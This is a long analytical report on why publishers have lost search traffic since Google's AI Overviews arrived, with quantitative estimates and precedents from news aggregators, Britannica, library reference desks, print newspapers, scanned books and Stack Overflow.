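Chatbots send more visits to other kinds of websites than to publishers. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports, from Similarweb data, that search engines sent 11.2 billion visits to 1,000 websites in June 2025, 0.8 billion fewer than a year earlier. ChatGPT sent them 397 million, or 82 percent of all visits from AI platforms, which implies that AI platforms sent about 486 million in total. News and media sites received only about 36 million visits from AI platforms that month.

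### Google's reply

Google disputes that it is sending fewer visitors to websites. In August 2025, Google's Liz Reid wrote that total unpaid clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from year to year and that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", according to Digiday. Nick Fox, a senior vice president, later told the BBC that "the web is thriving". Google also says that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week, but that figure alone doesn't show whether clicks are rising or falling.

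Both sides could be right, because publishers are only part of the web. If publishers received a tenth of Google's clicks and lost 40 percent of them, a 4.4 percent rise in clicks to all other sites would keep the total unchanged. Similarweb's 1,000 sites lost 6.7 percent of their search visits in the year to June 2025, while Chartbeat's publishers lost about 20 percent over nearly the same period, so publishers seem to have fared worse than the wider web. Reddit has probably gained clicks, and video sites may have too. Google hasn't published what it counts, so its total might even include clicks to YouTube, which it owns.

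Losses also vary among publishers. The combined search traffic of 44 large publishers rose 5 percent after AI Overviews launched, according to PPC Land's account of a study by the search marketing firm XSquareSEO. The gains went mainly to institutions such as the *New York Times*, the BBC and AP, while mid-sized digital titles lost heavily. However, these figures are outside estimates. Chartbeat, which measures traffic on the sites themselves, found losses even among large publishers.

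Reid's statement also predates most of the 40 percent fall and would be harder to defend for 2026. By SparkToro's rough count, clicks per US search to websites outside Google fell by more than a third between 2024 and 2026, so searches would have had to rise by 55 percent to keep total clicks level. Google could settle the matter by publishing its own counts.

### The 2024 election

The US election explains part of any fall measured from late 2024. According to Chartbeat figures reported by Library Learning Space (2026), Google Search referrals in November 2025 were a third lower than in November 2024 but only 21 percent lower than in May 2023. Referrals in November 2024 must have been about 18 percent above their May 2023 level, so a good part of the later fall was a return from that peak.

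The election can't explain the 40 percent, because it had been over for eight months by July 2025. July 2026 also included the end of the men's soccer World Cup, one of the events that Chartbeat expected to bring readers back.

### Social media

Social networks send publishers fewer readers than they used to. Chartbeat found that visits from all outside sources fell 24 percent between May 2023 and November 2025, a larger drop than from either Google Search or Discover. Visits from the remaining sources combined, including social networks, must therefore have fallen by more than 24 percent.

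The loss of social media traffic helps explain why a news site has fewer readers than in 2022, but not why Google sent it fewer in 2026. Visits from Facebook and Google are counted separately, so losing readers from Facebook doesn't lower the Google count. The timing doesn't fit either, because in Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*, social traffic is among the channels that stayed stable over the two years to early 2026, and only search dropped.

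### Changes to Google's ranking

Google often changes how it ranks pages, and a publisher can lose a large share of its visitors when it slips from first place to fifth. In late 2025, Ziff Davis's chief executive, Vivek Shah, was more worried about the general volatility of Google search than about AI, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. He said AI overviews appeared on 29 percent of the searches that brought most of the company's traffic, a slightly smaller share than before.

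Differences between similar publishers also suggest that overviews aren't the only cause. In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published Semrush estimates that average traffic over the previous twelve months was down 44 percent at the *Washington Post* and 43 percent at *Business Insider*, but up 16 percent at the *Guardian* and 15 percent at the BBC. These figures cover all traffic. They deserve some caution because the *Journal* first reported a fall of more than 85 percent for *Business Insider*, then corrected it.

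Ranking changes mostly move visits from one site to another, so they explain a single publisher's loss better than a loss across hundreds of publishers. They could still hurt publishers as a group if Google started to favor discussion threads and video. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that search visits to news publishers were steady until May 2024 and then fell. But the traffic data alone can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from the effect of Google's August 2024 ranking update, and the Reddit study has the same problem.

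The sudden drop in late 2025 raises the same problem. Search's share of North American page views fell by eight points in two quarters and then levelled off, but a gradual spread of overviews should have caused a gradual decline. Reddit's gain from overviews also faded in the autumn of 2025. The way Google distributed visits may have changed around then, whether through AI Mode, a jump in the number of overviews or a new ranking.

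### Readers who stopped coming on their own

Some publishers were losing loyal readers before AI answers became common. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that direct and branded traffic has been falling for some time and that AI is not the root cause. Branded traffic comes from people who type a publication's name into a search engine, so a reader who loses interest in a newspaper and stops googling its name appears in the data as a lost Google visit.

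Zhao and Berman's data support this for the earlier period. Direct visits to news publishers fell moderately before May 2024, while visits from search held steady. AI summaries in search results can't have caused that fall, because it came before them and happened outside search.

The pattern has since reversed, at least in Chartbeat's network. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct, internal and dark social traffic grew while visits from Google Search and Discover fell faster. If people had lost interest in these publications, direct visits should have fallen too. Waning loyalty, an older problem, therefore probably explains little of the latest drop.

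### How much of the 40 percent is AI?

The field experiment found that an overview cuts clicks by about 40 percent on the searches where it appears. Some overviews were already in place in July 2025, so only the additional ones can have contributed to the fall over the following year. If *e* is the share of clicks lost on an affected search, and overviews spread from a share *c*₀ of searches to a share *c*₁, then

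predicted fall = 1 − (1 − *e* × *c*₁)/(1 − *e* × *c*₀)

The first row of the table below uses Similarweb's estimates of the share of US searches that show overviews. The share may have been higher from the start for searches that lead to publishers. Digiday reports that in May 2025, overviews appeared on 20 of the *New York Post*'s top 100 search terms by traffic, 32 of the *Daily Mail*'s and 40 of *People*'s. The second and third rows therefore assume a higher share, and the third also assumes that overviews take more clicks on phones. The 60 percent figures in those rows are guesses.

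| | Coverage, mid-2025 | Coverage, mid-2026 | Clicks lost per affected search | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US average | 15% | 43% | 40% | 12% |
| Publishers more exposed | 30% | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Larger effect on phones | 30% | 60% | 60% | 22% |

All three predictions are well below 40 percent. Even if overviews had spread from 15 percent of searches to all of them, the predicted fall based on the experiment's estimate of the loss per search would be only 36 percent.

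Beyond the effect of Overviews, people moving from ordinary results to AI Mode would reduce visits by about 2 percent. Chatbots also replaced some searches that used to lead to publishers, and a reasonable guess is 5 to 10 percent over the year. Adding these to the lowest and highest predictions in the table gives a total fall of 18 to 31 percent, which is just under half to just over three quarters of the fall Chartbeat observed. The lower end seems more likely, because the upper end requires both higher coverage and a larger effect on phones, and nobody has measured either across publishers.

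Comparing traffic from Google Search and Google Discover gives a rough check on how much of the loss is specific to search. Discover recommends articles without a query, so AI answers don't replace it as they replace search results, but a general loss of interest in news should reduce traffic from both. During 2025, page views from Search fell 34 percent and those from Discover fell 16 percent. If Search would otherwise have fallen as much as Discover, something specific to search reduced it by a further 21 percent (1 − 0.66/0.84). The same calculation with the November figures, which show falls of 33 and 21 percent, gives 15 percent. Either way, causes specific to search account for about half of the fall or somewhat more. Those causes include ranking changes as well as AI, and Google also adjusts Discover for its own reasons.

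AI may also have caused some of the fall that these estimates leave unexplained. The experiment measured the average effect across all kinds of websites, and overviews may hurt publishers more than average. Similarweb found that the share of news searches ending without a visit to a news site rose from 56 to nearly 69 percent between May 2024 and May 2025. The share that led to a visit therefore fell by almost a third, whereas overviews on a fifth of searches should have reduced it by only about 8 percent. People may also rely on summaries more after a year than they did in a two-week study.

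Growth in searching makes the gap a little larger. If Google searches rose 5 percent over the year, a 40 percent fall in visits means that visits per search fell by 43 percent. The coverage estimates are also for the United States only, while Chartbeat's publishers are worldwide. In countries where Google shows fewer overviews, AI would account for less of the loss.

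## What did news aggregators do to the newspapers they linked to?

News aggregators brought small outlets more readers and left the largest ones with about as many as before, according to the most detailed study. An aggregator collects headlines and short extracts from many publications and links to the full articles. Google News, which launched in 2002, is the best known. Publishers complained about it much as they now complain about AI Overviews. Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of News Corp, said in 2009 that aggregators were misappropriating publishers' work, and Google replied that it sent publishers more than four billion clicks a month.

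### Losing the home page, gaining the article

Jeon and Nasr (2014), in *News Aggregators and Competition Among Newspapers on the Internet*, build a model of this dispute in which either side can be right. Two newspapers with different political leanings compete for readers, and each chooses which issues to cover well. Readers look at a home page and then open the good articles. The aggregator has no articles of its own, but its home page links to the best article on each issue. Readers who switch to it stop looking at a newspaper's home page ("business stealing"), but they open good articles from both newspapers instead of one ("readership expansion").

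A simplified version shows when a paper gains. Suppose that the papers cover different issues well and don't change their coverage. Reading a paper's home page takes 1 unit of attention, and reading its good articles takes *A* units. Let *s* be the share of readers who would otherwise choose this paper. Each reader who moves to the aggregator then costs the paper *s*(1 + *A*) on average. If the aggregator's readers open a fraction *p* of the paper's good articles, the paper gets back *pA*, so it gains when

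*pA* > *s*(1 + *A*)

Jeon and Nasr assume that readers open every good article, so *p* = 1. A newspaper with half the readers then gains only if people spend more time on its articles than on its home page. A newspaper with 1 percent of the readers gains almost regardless of how people divide that time, because it had few home page visits to lose. If both newspapers cover the same issues well, the aggregator shows readers nothing new and the gain disappears.

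This gives newspapers a reason to specialize. In the published version of the paper, the aggregator raises the quality of coverage only if readership expansion is large enough relative to business stealing, and it could either raise or lower newspapers' profits. Jeon told the American Economic Association that data were needed to determine which effect is larger, and that existing studies suggested it was expansion.

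### When Google News closed in Spain

The best of those data come from Spain, where a new law required aggregators to pay publishers for extracts and did not let publishers waive the fee. Google, which showed no advertising on Google News, closed the Spanish edition on December 16, 2014.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used browsing records from Spanish desktop users of Microsoft software. They paired 2,317 people who had used Google News with 2,317 who had not, matching them on how they read news after Google News closed in Spain. Both groups then had the same means of finding news, so similar reading suggested similar tastes. Athey and colleagues could therefore attribute any difference in reading before the closure to Google News, unless using it had left lasting habits. Matching people on their reading before the closure instead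 gave broadly similar results.

While Google News was open, its users viewed about 20 percent more news pages than the users they were paired with, counting views of Google News's own home page. They viewed about 10 percent more pages on publishers' sites, and the table breaks down this 10 percent figure. The table's numbers are differences in logarithms multiplied by 100. Small values are close to percentages, but 45 corresponds to about 56 percent.

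| Pages viewed by Google News users, compared with their pairs | All publishers | Top 20 | Smaller outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | +29 | +20 | +45 |
| Home pages | −9 | −14 | +5 (could be chance) |
| All pages | +10 | +2 (could be chance) | +26 |

As the model predicts, the top 20 publishers gained article views and lost home page views. The two changes roughly canceled out, but the publishers may still have lost money because home pages earned more from advertising than articles did. Google News users also spent more time on publishers' sites than the users they were paired with, so they weren't just glancing at the extra articles.

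The closure of Google News most reduced the reading of news that was hard to find elsewhere. Reading of breaking stories on topics that a person's usual newspapers covered thinly fell by almost 70 percent, while reading of older stories on well-covered topics fell by less than 20 percent. People could still easily find a report on Real Madrid, but they had more trouble finding new stories that their usual papers had missed, and mostly didn't replace that reading.

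More readers for small outlets do not necessarily mean more journalism. If a small site mostly rewrites other papers' reporting, it may be drawing its extra visits away from the paper that paid for the work. Athey and colleagues did not measure how much original reporting the small outlets did.

### A second estimate from Spain

Calzada and Gil (2016), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, studied the same closure using Similarweb's estimates of total visits to each newspaper's site. In the published version, they put the loss at 8 to 14 percent of daily visits and found signs that advertising revenue fell. They compared 50 Spanish outlets with French and Italian ones, according to a summary of that version, Smith School of Business' *A Google Tax May Be a Bad Idea After All*. Sports and regional outlets lost the most, and business outlets had no measurable loss.

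Those figures are surprisingly large. They are similar to the 10 percent that Athey and colleagues found, but that 10 percent applies only to people who used Google News, whereas Calzada and Gil counted everyone's visits. If a quarter of readers used Google News and cut their reading by 10 percent, total reading would fall by only 2.5 percent. The two studies used different units, visits and page views, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

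The studies also differ on direct visits to newspaper sites. Athey and colleagues found that Google News users made more of them after the service closed, while Calzada and Gil's 2016 draft reports a 14 percent fall. The choice of comparison country may partly explain the difference. The attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015 sent French news traffic up sharply, which made Spanish traffic look worse by comparison. In the draft, the estimated loss shrank from about 20 percent to 11 percent once Calzada and Gil allowed for a separate trend in France. Both studies support the view that Google News added visits overall, but Athey and colleagues' study is the better guide to how many because it followed individual readers.

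### Do longer extracts cost clicks?

If extracts satisfied readers, shortening them should have sent more readers to newspapers. Germany provided a test in October 2014. Google told publishers that it would show their full extracts and images only if they gave up any claim to payment. A group of publishers refused, and on October 23 Google cut their entries to short excerpts without pictures. The largest of them, Axel Springer, which owns *Bild* and *Die Welt*, accepted Google's terms on November 5.

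Calzada and Gil found no significant change in visits across all the outlets that had refused. The published version of their paper reports that visits to Axel Springer's sites fell by 8 percent. Springer's chief executive said that its traffic from Google News had dropped by almost 80 percent. The shorter extracts clearly didn't help, but rival papers still had full extracts and pictures on the same page, so some readers probably clicked on those instead. The test lasted only two weeks, and it can't show what would have happened if Google had shortened everyone's extracts.

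An earlier dispute in the United States involved much longer texts. Google News paid for a license to host stories from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency owned by American newspapers and broadcasters, on its own site. Google stopped adding AP stories on December 23, 2009, during contract talks, and they stayed off for about seven weeks. Yahoo! News kept its AP stories throughout. *Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) compared where people went immediately after visiting each service.

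When Google News had no AP stories, its visitors' odds of going on to a news site rather than another kind of site fell by 28 percent relative to Yahoo! News. Local sites and well-known national ones lost the most. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, but the odds nearly doubled when the stories were fully back in October 2010. This more than reversed the fall, so something else may have changed in between. Chiou and Tucker suggest that the returning stories took the best positions on the page.

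They also estimate that news sites lost about 110 million visits a month. This is probably too high, because it treats a 28 percent fall in the odds as a 28 percent fall in visits. By their figures, about 40 percent of clicks from Google News went to US news sites. If the total number of clicks stayed the same, a 28 percent fall in the odds would reduce that share to about 32 percent. That is a 19 percent fall, or about 76 million visits.

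The AP case is the strongest evidence that people may keep reading after seeing a substantial text. Someone who read an AP report on Michigan's economy could go on to the *Detroit News* for more. But that visit went to another publication covering the same story, and the AP received only a license fee.

### Small outlets did not always gain

The strongest evidence against a general benefit for small outlets also comes from Germany. In August 2014, several smaller aggregators, including GMX and Web.de, dropped publishers that belonged to the same group as Axel Springer. *Competing for Attention on Information Platforms* (Meyer, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2022) used audited traffic figures to compare 57 local news outlets in the group with 83 outside it. On average, being dropped made no difference to traffic. Larger outlets tended to lose visits, while roughly the smallest 45 percent seem to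 have gained some.

Meyer and colleagues argue that readers who see many papers side by side pick the names they recognize, so a small paper can lose readers to a bigger one listed next to it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Spanish result. In Spain, the aggregator disappeared for every outlet at once, while in Germany the outlets that remained could take readers from those that left. The German study also compares the 18 months before March 2013 with the 18 months after August 2014, and other things could easily have changed over that time.

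### Answers on the results page before AI

Before AI Overviews, Google was already placing short passages called featured snippets above its results. It copies each one from a single web page and links to the source. A knowledge panel is a box of facts about a person, place or thing, often with a few sentences from Wikipedia. Someone who searches for Clara Schumann can learn when she was born and whom she married without opening a page.

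McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, found that Google brought Wikipedia a large share of its readers but significantly reduced its traffic by showing Wikipedia's content on the results page. *Google2Wiki*, a paper on searches that lead to Wikipedia, also links a substantial drop in page views to the knowledge panel, which it dates to 2015.

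The drop in Wikipedia's traffic from Google is weak evidence by itself that direct answers replaced visits. When Similarweb reported the 11 percent fall, its head of search marketing suggested that Google might have started ranking companies' own sites above their Wikipedia entries, according to Search Engine Journal. The steady rise in zero-click searches before 2024 also fits the view that direct answers replaced visits, but people may also have been searching more often for things that never required a click.

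Even so, the contrast with news makes sense. Readers learn from a headline about a minister's resignation that there is a story to read, whereas someone looking up a composer's date of birth usually wants nothing more.

### How far does the comparison carry over?

The table compares the services by what the reader sees. The row on whether a text completes the reader's task is a judgment about typical use, because the answer varies by reader.

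| | Google News | AP story on Google News | Snippet or knowledge panel | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text shown | Headline and a few sentences | A short news report | One passage or a box of facts | Summary of several pages | Longer written answer |
| Completes the task? | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, for a simple fact | Often | Usually |
| Links to sources | The headline itself | Related coverage, near the story | With the passage or box | In the summary, with ordinary results below | In the answer |
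| Follow-up questions | No | No | Only by searching again | Increasingly, through AI Mode | Yes |
| Effect on visits | Up for small outlets, flat for large ones | Up for other news sites | Down for Wikipedia | Down overall | Probably down further |

Like Google News, AI Overviews can show people sources they didn't know about. But they also often give people what they need without a visit to the source, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out when they warn against applying the aggregator findings directly. Length alone doesn't determine whether people visit the source. The AP reports were longer than many overviews and still led people to news sites, while a knowledge panel can make a visit unnecessary by showing a single date. The AP's readers had come to browse the news, whereas many people who use a search engine have a single question.

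Google News and AI overviews also differ in what they replaced. Without Google News, Spanish readers had to find stories through newspapers' home pages, ordinary searches or friends, and they missed many of them. A person who searches without an overview still gets a ranked page of links, so an overview adds less to finding sources than Google News did.

The inequality from the newspaper model becomes simpler for a search. There is usually no home page visit to lose, because the overview competes with the page the site wants people to open. The site gains if *p*, the chance that someone opens its page when the overview is shown, is greater than *s*, the chance without it. An overview will probably reduce visits to a page that usually ranks first, because *s* is high. If a page ranks so low that nobody would have scrolled to it, *s* is close to zero and even a few clicks are a gain.

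The finding of expansion carries over best to obscure sources, which an AI overview can help if it links to them and leaves the reader wanting more than the summary provides. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the Reddit communities that gained most were small, like the Spanish outlets that Google News helped. But the Reddit communities' gain faded after AI Mode arrived, and no aggregator in these studies let readers ask a follow-up question instead of opening another article. Some of the expansion may also persist for news, because an early summary of a breaking story is soon out of date.

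For ordinary factual questions, the older direct answers are a better precedent than Google News. Publishers lost visits when Google News closed in Spain, but they would probably not lose them if Google stopped showing overviews. In a field experiment, people clicked through to more websites when researchers hid the overviews.

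## What happened to libraries, encyclopaedias and print when the web arrived?

People looked up far more once computers and the web made it easy, but the effects on older sources varied widely. Reference desks at large university libraries received nearly two thirds fewer questions, and Encyclopaedia Britannica's sales fell by about three quarters in the 1990s. The *Washington Post*'s website took only a few readers from the printed paper, while many obscure old books sold better after Google put free copies online.

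### More use, less income

When something gets cheaper, people often use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more things. More recently, paper consumption rose sharply as computers spread, although *Business Week* had predicted that they would create a "paperless office" (Gentzkow, 2006, *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*).

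A rise in total use doesn't necessarily help the old supplier, whose income is the total number of uses, times its share of them, times what it earns from each. If total use grows by a fraction *g*, the share changes from *s*₀ to *s*₁, and income per use changes from *v*₀ to *v*₁, the supplier's income falls when

(1 + *g*) × (*s*₁/*s*₀) × (*v*₁/*v*₀) < 1

If people look things up three times as often, but the old supplier's share of lookups falls from 90 to 20 percent, the supplier loses a third of its income even if it still earns as much per lookup.

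Britannica lost market share, and the price of encyclopaedias fell. In 1990, a printed set cost $1,500 to $2,000 and the company's sales reached a record $650 million, according to a teaching case from the Tuck School of Business. In 1993, Microsoft released Encarta, an encyclopaedia on CD-ROM, for less than $100. It had licensed much of the text from Funk & Wagnalls, whose encyclopaedia sold in supermarkets. If every buyer had switched from a $1,500 set to a $100 disc, keeping total spending level would have required fifteen times as many buyers, and the money would have gone to Microsoft rather than Britannica.

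Many people got Encarta without paying the $100. Microsoft arranged for manufacturers to install it on millions of new computers, as the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported, because it earned Windows revenue from each computer sold. Britannica was still selling through home visits and shopping mall kiosks. By 1999, Britannica's sales had fallen 74 percent to an estimated $168 million, according to the company profile *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc*, although the two sales figures behind that percentage come from different sources.

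Greenstein (2017), in *The Reference Wars*, links Britannica's sharp decline to competition from Encarta. Wikipedia, which started in 2001, came too late to have caused it. Greenstein argues that Britannica's managers saw the threat and had the technical skill to respond, but struggled to run the old business and a new one inside the same firm.

Sales of printed sets were also a poor measure of how much people looked things up. Britannica's market research found that the typical owner opened the volumes less than once a year, according to a study quoted in Little Green Footballs' *Wikipedia Didn't Kill Britannica. Windows Did*. Many parents bought a set to give their children an advantage at school, and a home computer could serve the same purpose.

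When Britannica gave up print in 2012, it had sold only 8,000 sets of the last edition, and another 4,000 were in a warehouse (TechTarget's *The bad example set by the Britannica online edition*). Print made up less than 1 percent of sales (Rebora, 2012). About half a million people paid for online access, and more than 100 million could use it through libraries and schools, according to Fortune's *A bittersweet bye bye to Britannica* (2012). But the company survived mainly by selling teaching materials and other education products. The online encyclopaedia brought in only 15 percent of revenue and these products brought in the rest, according to figures from CNN in Boing Boing's *Encyclopedia Britannica done with books* (2012).

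### Fewer questions at the reference desk

Reference librarians help people find information. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) represents large research libraries in the United States and Canada, most of them at universities. Its median library answered 125,103 reference questions in 1991, 155,336 in 1996 and 55,416 in 2009. The number fell 64 percent from its peak while student numbers grew, so questions per student fell from roughly 8.5 to 2.4 a year.

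The decline began in 1997, the year before Google was founded, when people were already using earlier search engines. Web search is a likely cause, but libraries were also putting catalogues and journals online, which let students find things without asking a librarian.

Some of the missing questions may have moved to email and chat, but probably not many. Even in 2019, only 16 percent of academic libraries' reference contacts were online, according to C&RL News. If ARL had missed that share of questions in 2009, the true figure would have been about 66,000, still 58 percent below the peak. ARL notes that people who still came to the desk often needed more help than before, so librarians' work fell by less than the number of questions.

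Large research libraries weren't typical, either. Applegate found in *Whose Decline?* that questions per librarian rose between 2002 and 2004 at universities that mainly award degrees up to the master's level. In public libraries, reference questions rose from 285 million in 1996 to 302 million in 2003, according to the American Library Association's *Public Libraries in the United States Statistical trends, 1990-2003*. Questions to librarians could therefore still rise slightly after web search arrived, at least for the first several years.

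People kept using university libraries after the web arrived. Visits to American academic libraries rose from 842 million in 1998 to 1,054 million in 2008 (ALA's *Academic libraries in the United States Statistical trends*). At the median ARL library, borrowing from other libraries nearly tripled between 1991 and 2009, and attendance at classes on using the library doubled. Students still needed books and places to work, and learning about more books may have led them to request more.

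Libraries lost very few questions compared with the growth of web search. If each of the 79 libraries in the ARL series lost as many as the median one, the total would be about 8 million a year, which is less than a minute of Google's current traffic. Staff numbers at these libraries fell only 8 percent between 1991 and 2009. Universities paid for the reference desk out of their budgets, so libraries, unlike websites that depend on advertising, lost no income when students googled a question instead of asking it.

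### Readers who use both

Newspapers feared that free websites would take readers from their printed editions. The evidence seemed to show the opposite, because people who read a paper online were more likely to read it in print too. Gentzkow analysed a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area between 2000 and 2003. Of those who had read the *Washington Post*'s website in the past day, 59 percent had also read the printed *Post*, compared with 40 percent of everyone else.

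This could mean that the two editions were complements, each making people want the other more, or that some people simply like news. Someone who follows politics closely may read the paper at breakfast and the website at work, and would read the paper even more if the website closed.

Gentzkow's model separates the two explanations. Let *u* be the value a person gets from reading print only, online only, both or neither. The model measures the interaction between the editions as

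Γ = [*u*(both) − *u*(online)] − [*u*(print) − *u*(neither)]

Γ is the value the printed paper adds for someone who has read the website, minus the value it adds for someone who hasn't. The two editions are substitutes if Γ is negative, meaning that reading one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it is positive. Many people will read both editions if Γ is positive, but also if people who like news tend to like both, so the number of such readers doesn't show which explanation is right.

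Gentzkow also used differences in people's internet access to test whether the *Post*'s website and printed paper were complements. Internet access at work or a fast connection at home made the website easier to read but shouldn't have changed how much people liked the printed paper. If the two were complements, people with easier access should have read more print. In a simple version of the test, online reading that resulted from easier access made people much less likely to read the printed paper.

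The survey also asked what people had read in the past day and over the past five weekdays. People who find the editions complementary should tend to read both on some days and neither on others. Keen news readers who treat the editions as substitutes should read each one often, but more often on different days than on the same day.

The full model combines both kinds of evidence. The table shows how the estimated effect of the website changes as the model allows for more differences between people.

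| Differences between people that the model allows for | Effect of the website on daily print readers |
|---|---|
| None | +52,000 |
| Age, education, job and other recorded traits | +26,000 |
| Recorded traits and unrecorded tastes | −27,000 |

The apparent benefit to print came entirely from differences between readers. After accounting for them, Gentzkow found that the website reduced the *Post*'s print readership by 1.5 percent. Differences between users may also explain why so many people who use ChatGPT still visit Google.

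The website also greatly expanded reading. It had about 406,000 local readers a day, or 15 for each print reader lost. Without the website, 69 percent of the people who read only the online edition would have read neither the *Post* nor its rival, the *Washington Times*, though some might have turned to television or another news site. A print reader was worth about 75 cents a day to the company and an online reader about 16 cents, so the *Post* needed roughly five new online readers to make up for each lost print reader, and it had three times that many. Allowing roughly for running costs, Gentzkow found that the website lost money at first, but that growth in online advertising had made it profitable by 2004.

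Gentzkow concluded that online newspapers did not appear to threaten the survival of print. Over the next decade and a half, American newspapers lost most of their advertising revenue. His estimate of lost readers may well have been right, but he assumed that each reader would keep bringing in the same advertising revenue, and he studied only the *Post*'s own website. Advertisers could soon reach the same people more cheaply through search engines, classified sites and social networks. The study was mainly about *s* in the formula above, but the fall in *v* was the greater danger to newspapers.

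### When a free copy sells the book

Free access can also increase sales of the original. Between 2005 and 2009, Google scanned out-of-copyright books from Harvard's Widener Library and put their searchable full text online. Staff scanned the books shelf by shelf, so a book's popularity was largely unrelated to when it was scanned. In *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, Nagaraj and Reimers (2023) could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare scanned books with others that Google scanned later or not at all.

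They collected US sales figures for 9,204 titles and found that scanning raised sales of printed copies by 4.8 percent. The chance that a title sold at least one copy in a given year rose by 7.7 percentage points, an increase of nearly half. Sales rose by more than 30 percent for books that had sold between 1 and 500 copies in the two years before the project. Sales of more popular books did not change significantly. Like the small Spanish news outlets that gained from Google News, the obscure books had few buyers to lose and many possible readers who had never heard of them.

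Other results support this explanation. Sales also rose for unscanned books if Google had scanned another title by the same author. Small publishers seem to have discovered forgotten books, and their new editions account for about half of the sales gain. But loans at Harvard fell by about 5 percent. People there already had a catalogue and specialist librarians to help them find books, so the free copy was more likely to replace a loan.

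The size of the sales gain is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works* (2019), put it at about 35 percent. An alternative method in the published paper also gives about 35 percent, but with a margin of error from roughly zero to 80 percent. The estimates vary so much partly because 92 percent of the titles had sold no copies in the two years before scanning began, which makes percentage changes hard to define.

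The 4.8 percent also counts every title equally, so it doesn't mean that publishers sold 4.8 percent more copies in total. Nagaraj and Reimers apply a 5 percent gain to average sales of 5,000 copies and estimate that publishers earned about $3,750 more per scanned book, which cost Google about $16 to scan. But a few popular books account for most of that average, and Nagaraj and Reimers found no gain for popular books, so the typical publisher probably earned much less.

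Nagaraj and Reimers point out that reading a whole book on Google's site was inconvenient, which gave people a reason to buy the printed copy. An AI answer is usually more convenient than the page it draws on, so their study is a poor guide to quick factual questions.

### What can these cases predict?

The table compares the four cases. Nobody measured total use in a consistent way, so that column is partly a judgment.

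| | Total use | Use of the old source | Income of the old source | Who paid for the content afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University reference desks | Up enormously, counting web searches | Down 64% from 1996 to 2009 | Did not depend on the number of questions | Universities paid librarians, and advertisers paid for search and many websites |
| Britannica | Almost certainly up | Print ended in 2012 | Company sales down about 74% from 1990 to 1999 | Microsoft, then Wikipedia's volunteers and donors; schools and subscribers at Britannica |
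| Old books scanned by Google | Up | Typical print sales up about 5%, Harvard loans down about 5% | Up for some small publishers, unclear overall | Google paid for scanning; the books were already written |
| Printed *Washington Post* | Up | Down 1.5% because of the website | Print profit down $5.5 million a year because of the website | The *Post*, from advertising and print sales |

Total use rose in all four cases, which is weak evidence that AI answers will increase the number of questions people ask. If total use rose in only 70 percent of such cases, four picked at random would still all show an increase about a quarter of the time. And these four weren't picked at random. They are well known because something striking happened and someone kept records.

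Other precedents support either side, so citing only one would largely decide the answer in advance. Record companies sued radio stations in the 1920s because they thought broadcasts would hurt sales, then found that airplay increased sales so much that by the 1950s they were bribing disc jockeys. Yet almost all studies of music and film piracy find that free copies reduced sales, according to a review that Nagaraj and Reimers quote.

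A forecast can also depend on when it is made. The number of reference questions at libraries grew in the five years to 1996, then fell by a third over the next five. A librarian looking only at the earlier figures could have concluded that the internet was good for reference desks.

These cases are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting percentages. For a website that AI answers draw on, the main questions are whether the answer fully meets the reader's need, whether the site earns money from each visit, and who gets the income from the new service. The *Post* kept the new revenue because it owned the website that took its print readers, but a gardening site that loses readers to AI Mode doesn't own that service.

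AI search depends on new pages, and none of the four cases closely matches it in this respect. Google Books used finished works, and Encarta drew on a licensed encyclopaedia.

Someone who correctly predicts a supplier's decline can still be wrong about what happens to the kind of content it produces. In 1999, someone looking at Britannica's accounts might reasonably have predicted a shortage of new encyclopaedia articles, since the company that paid experts to write them was shrinking. But huge numbers of volunteers then wrote articles for Wikipedia.

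## When a site loses readers, does it also lose writers?

Some sites lose writers too, depending on why people write there. Programmers have almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow since ChatGPT appeared. Wikipedia has fewer readers than in 2016 but more edits. Several companies that pay writers have cut staff or closed, blaming lost search traffic. The main study of how news publishers responded to AI ends just before AI Overviews arrived, so it doesn't measure their effect.

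### Programmers stop asking

Programmers write on Stack Overflow without pay. Each question becomes a public page, so when someone asks a chatbot instead, the site loses both a reader and a writer.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) gives the best early estimate. It uses difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with four similar sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Two of these served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Relative to those sites, questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 percent over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25 percent by the end of that period. The true effect was probably larger, because some people on the other four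 sites were using ChatGPT too.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also measured visits. They estimated what Stack Overflow's traffic would have been without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of other popular websites that had matched it closely before ChatGPT. Actual traffic was about 1 million visitors a day, or 12 percent, lower than this estimate. Questions also fell compared with the same months a year earlier, but posts in Reddit communities on the same programming topics did not. Burtch and colleagues think Reddit's stronger social ties protected it.

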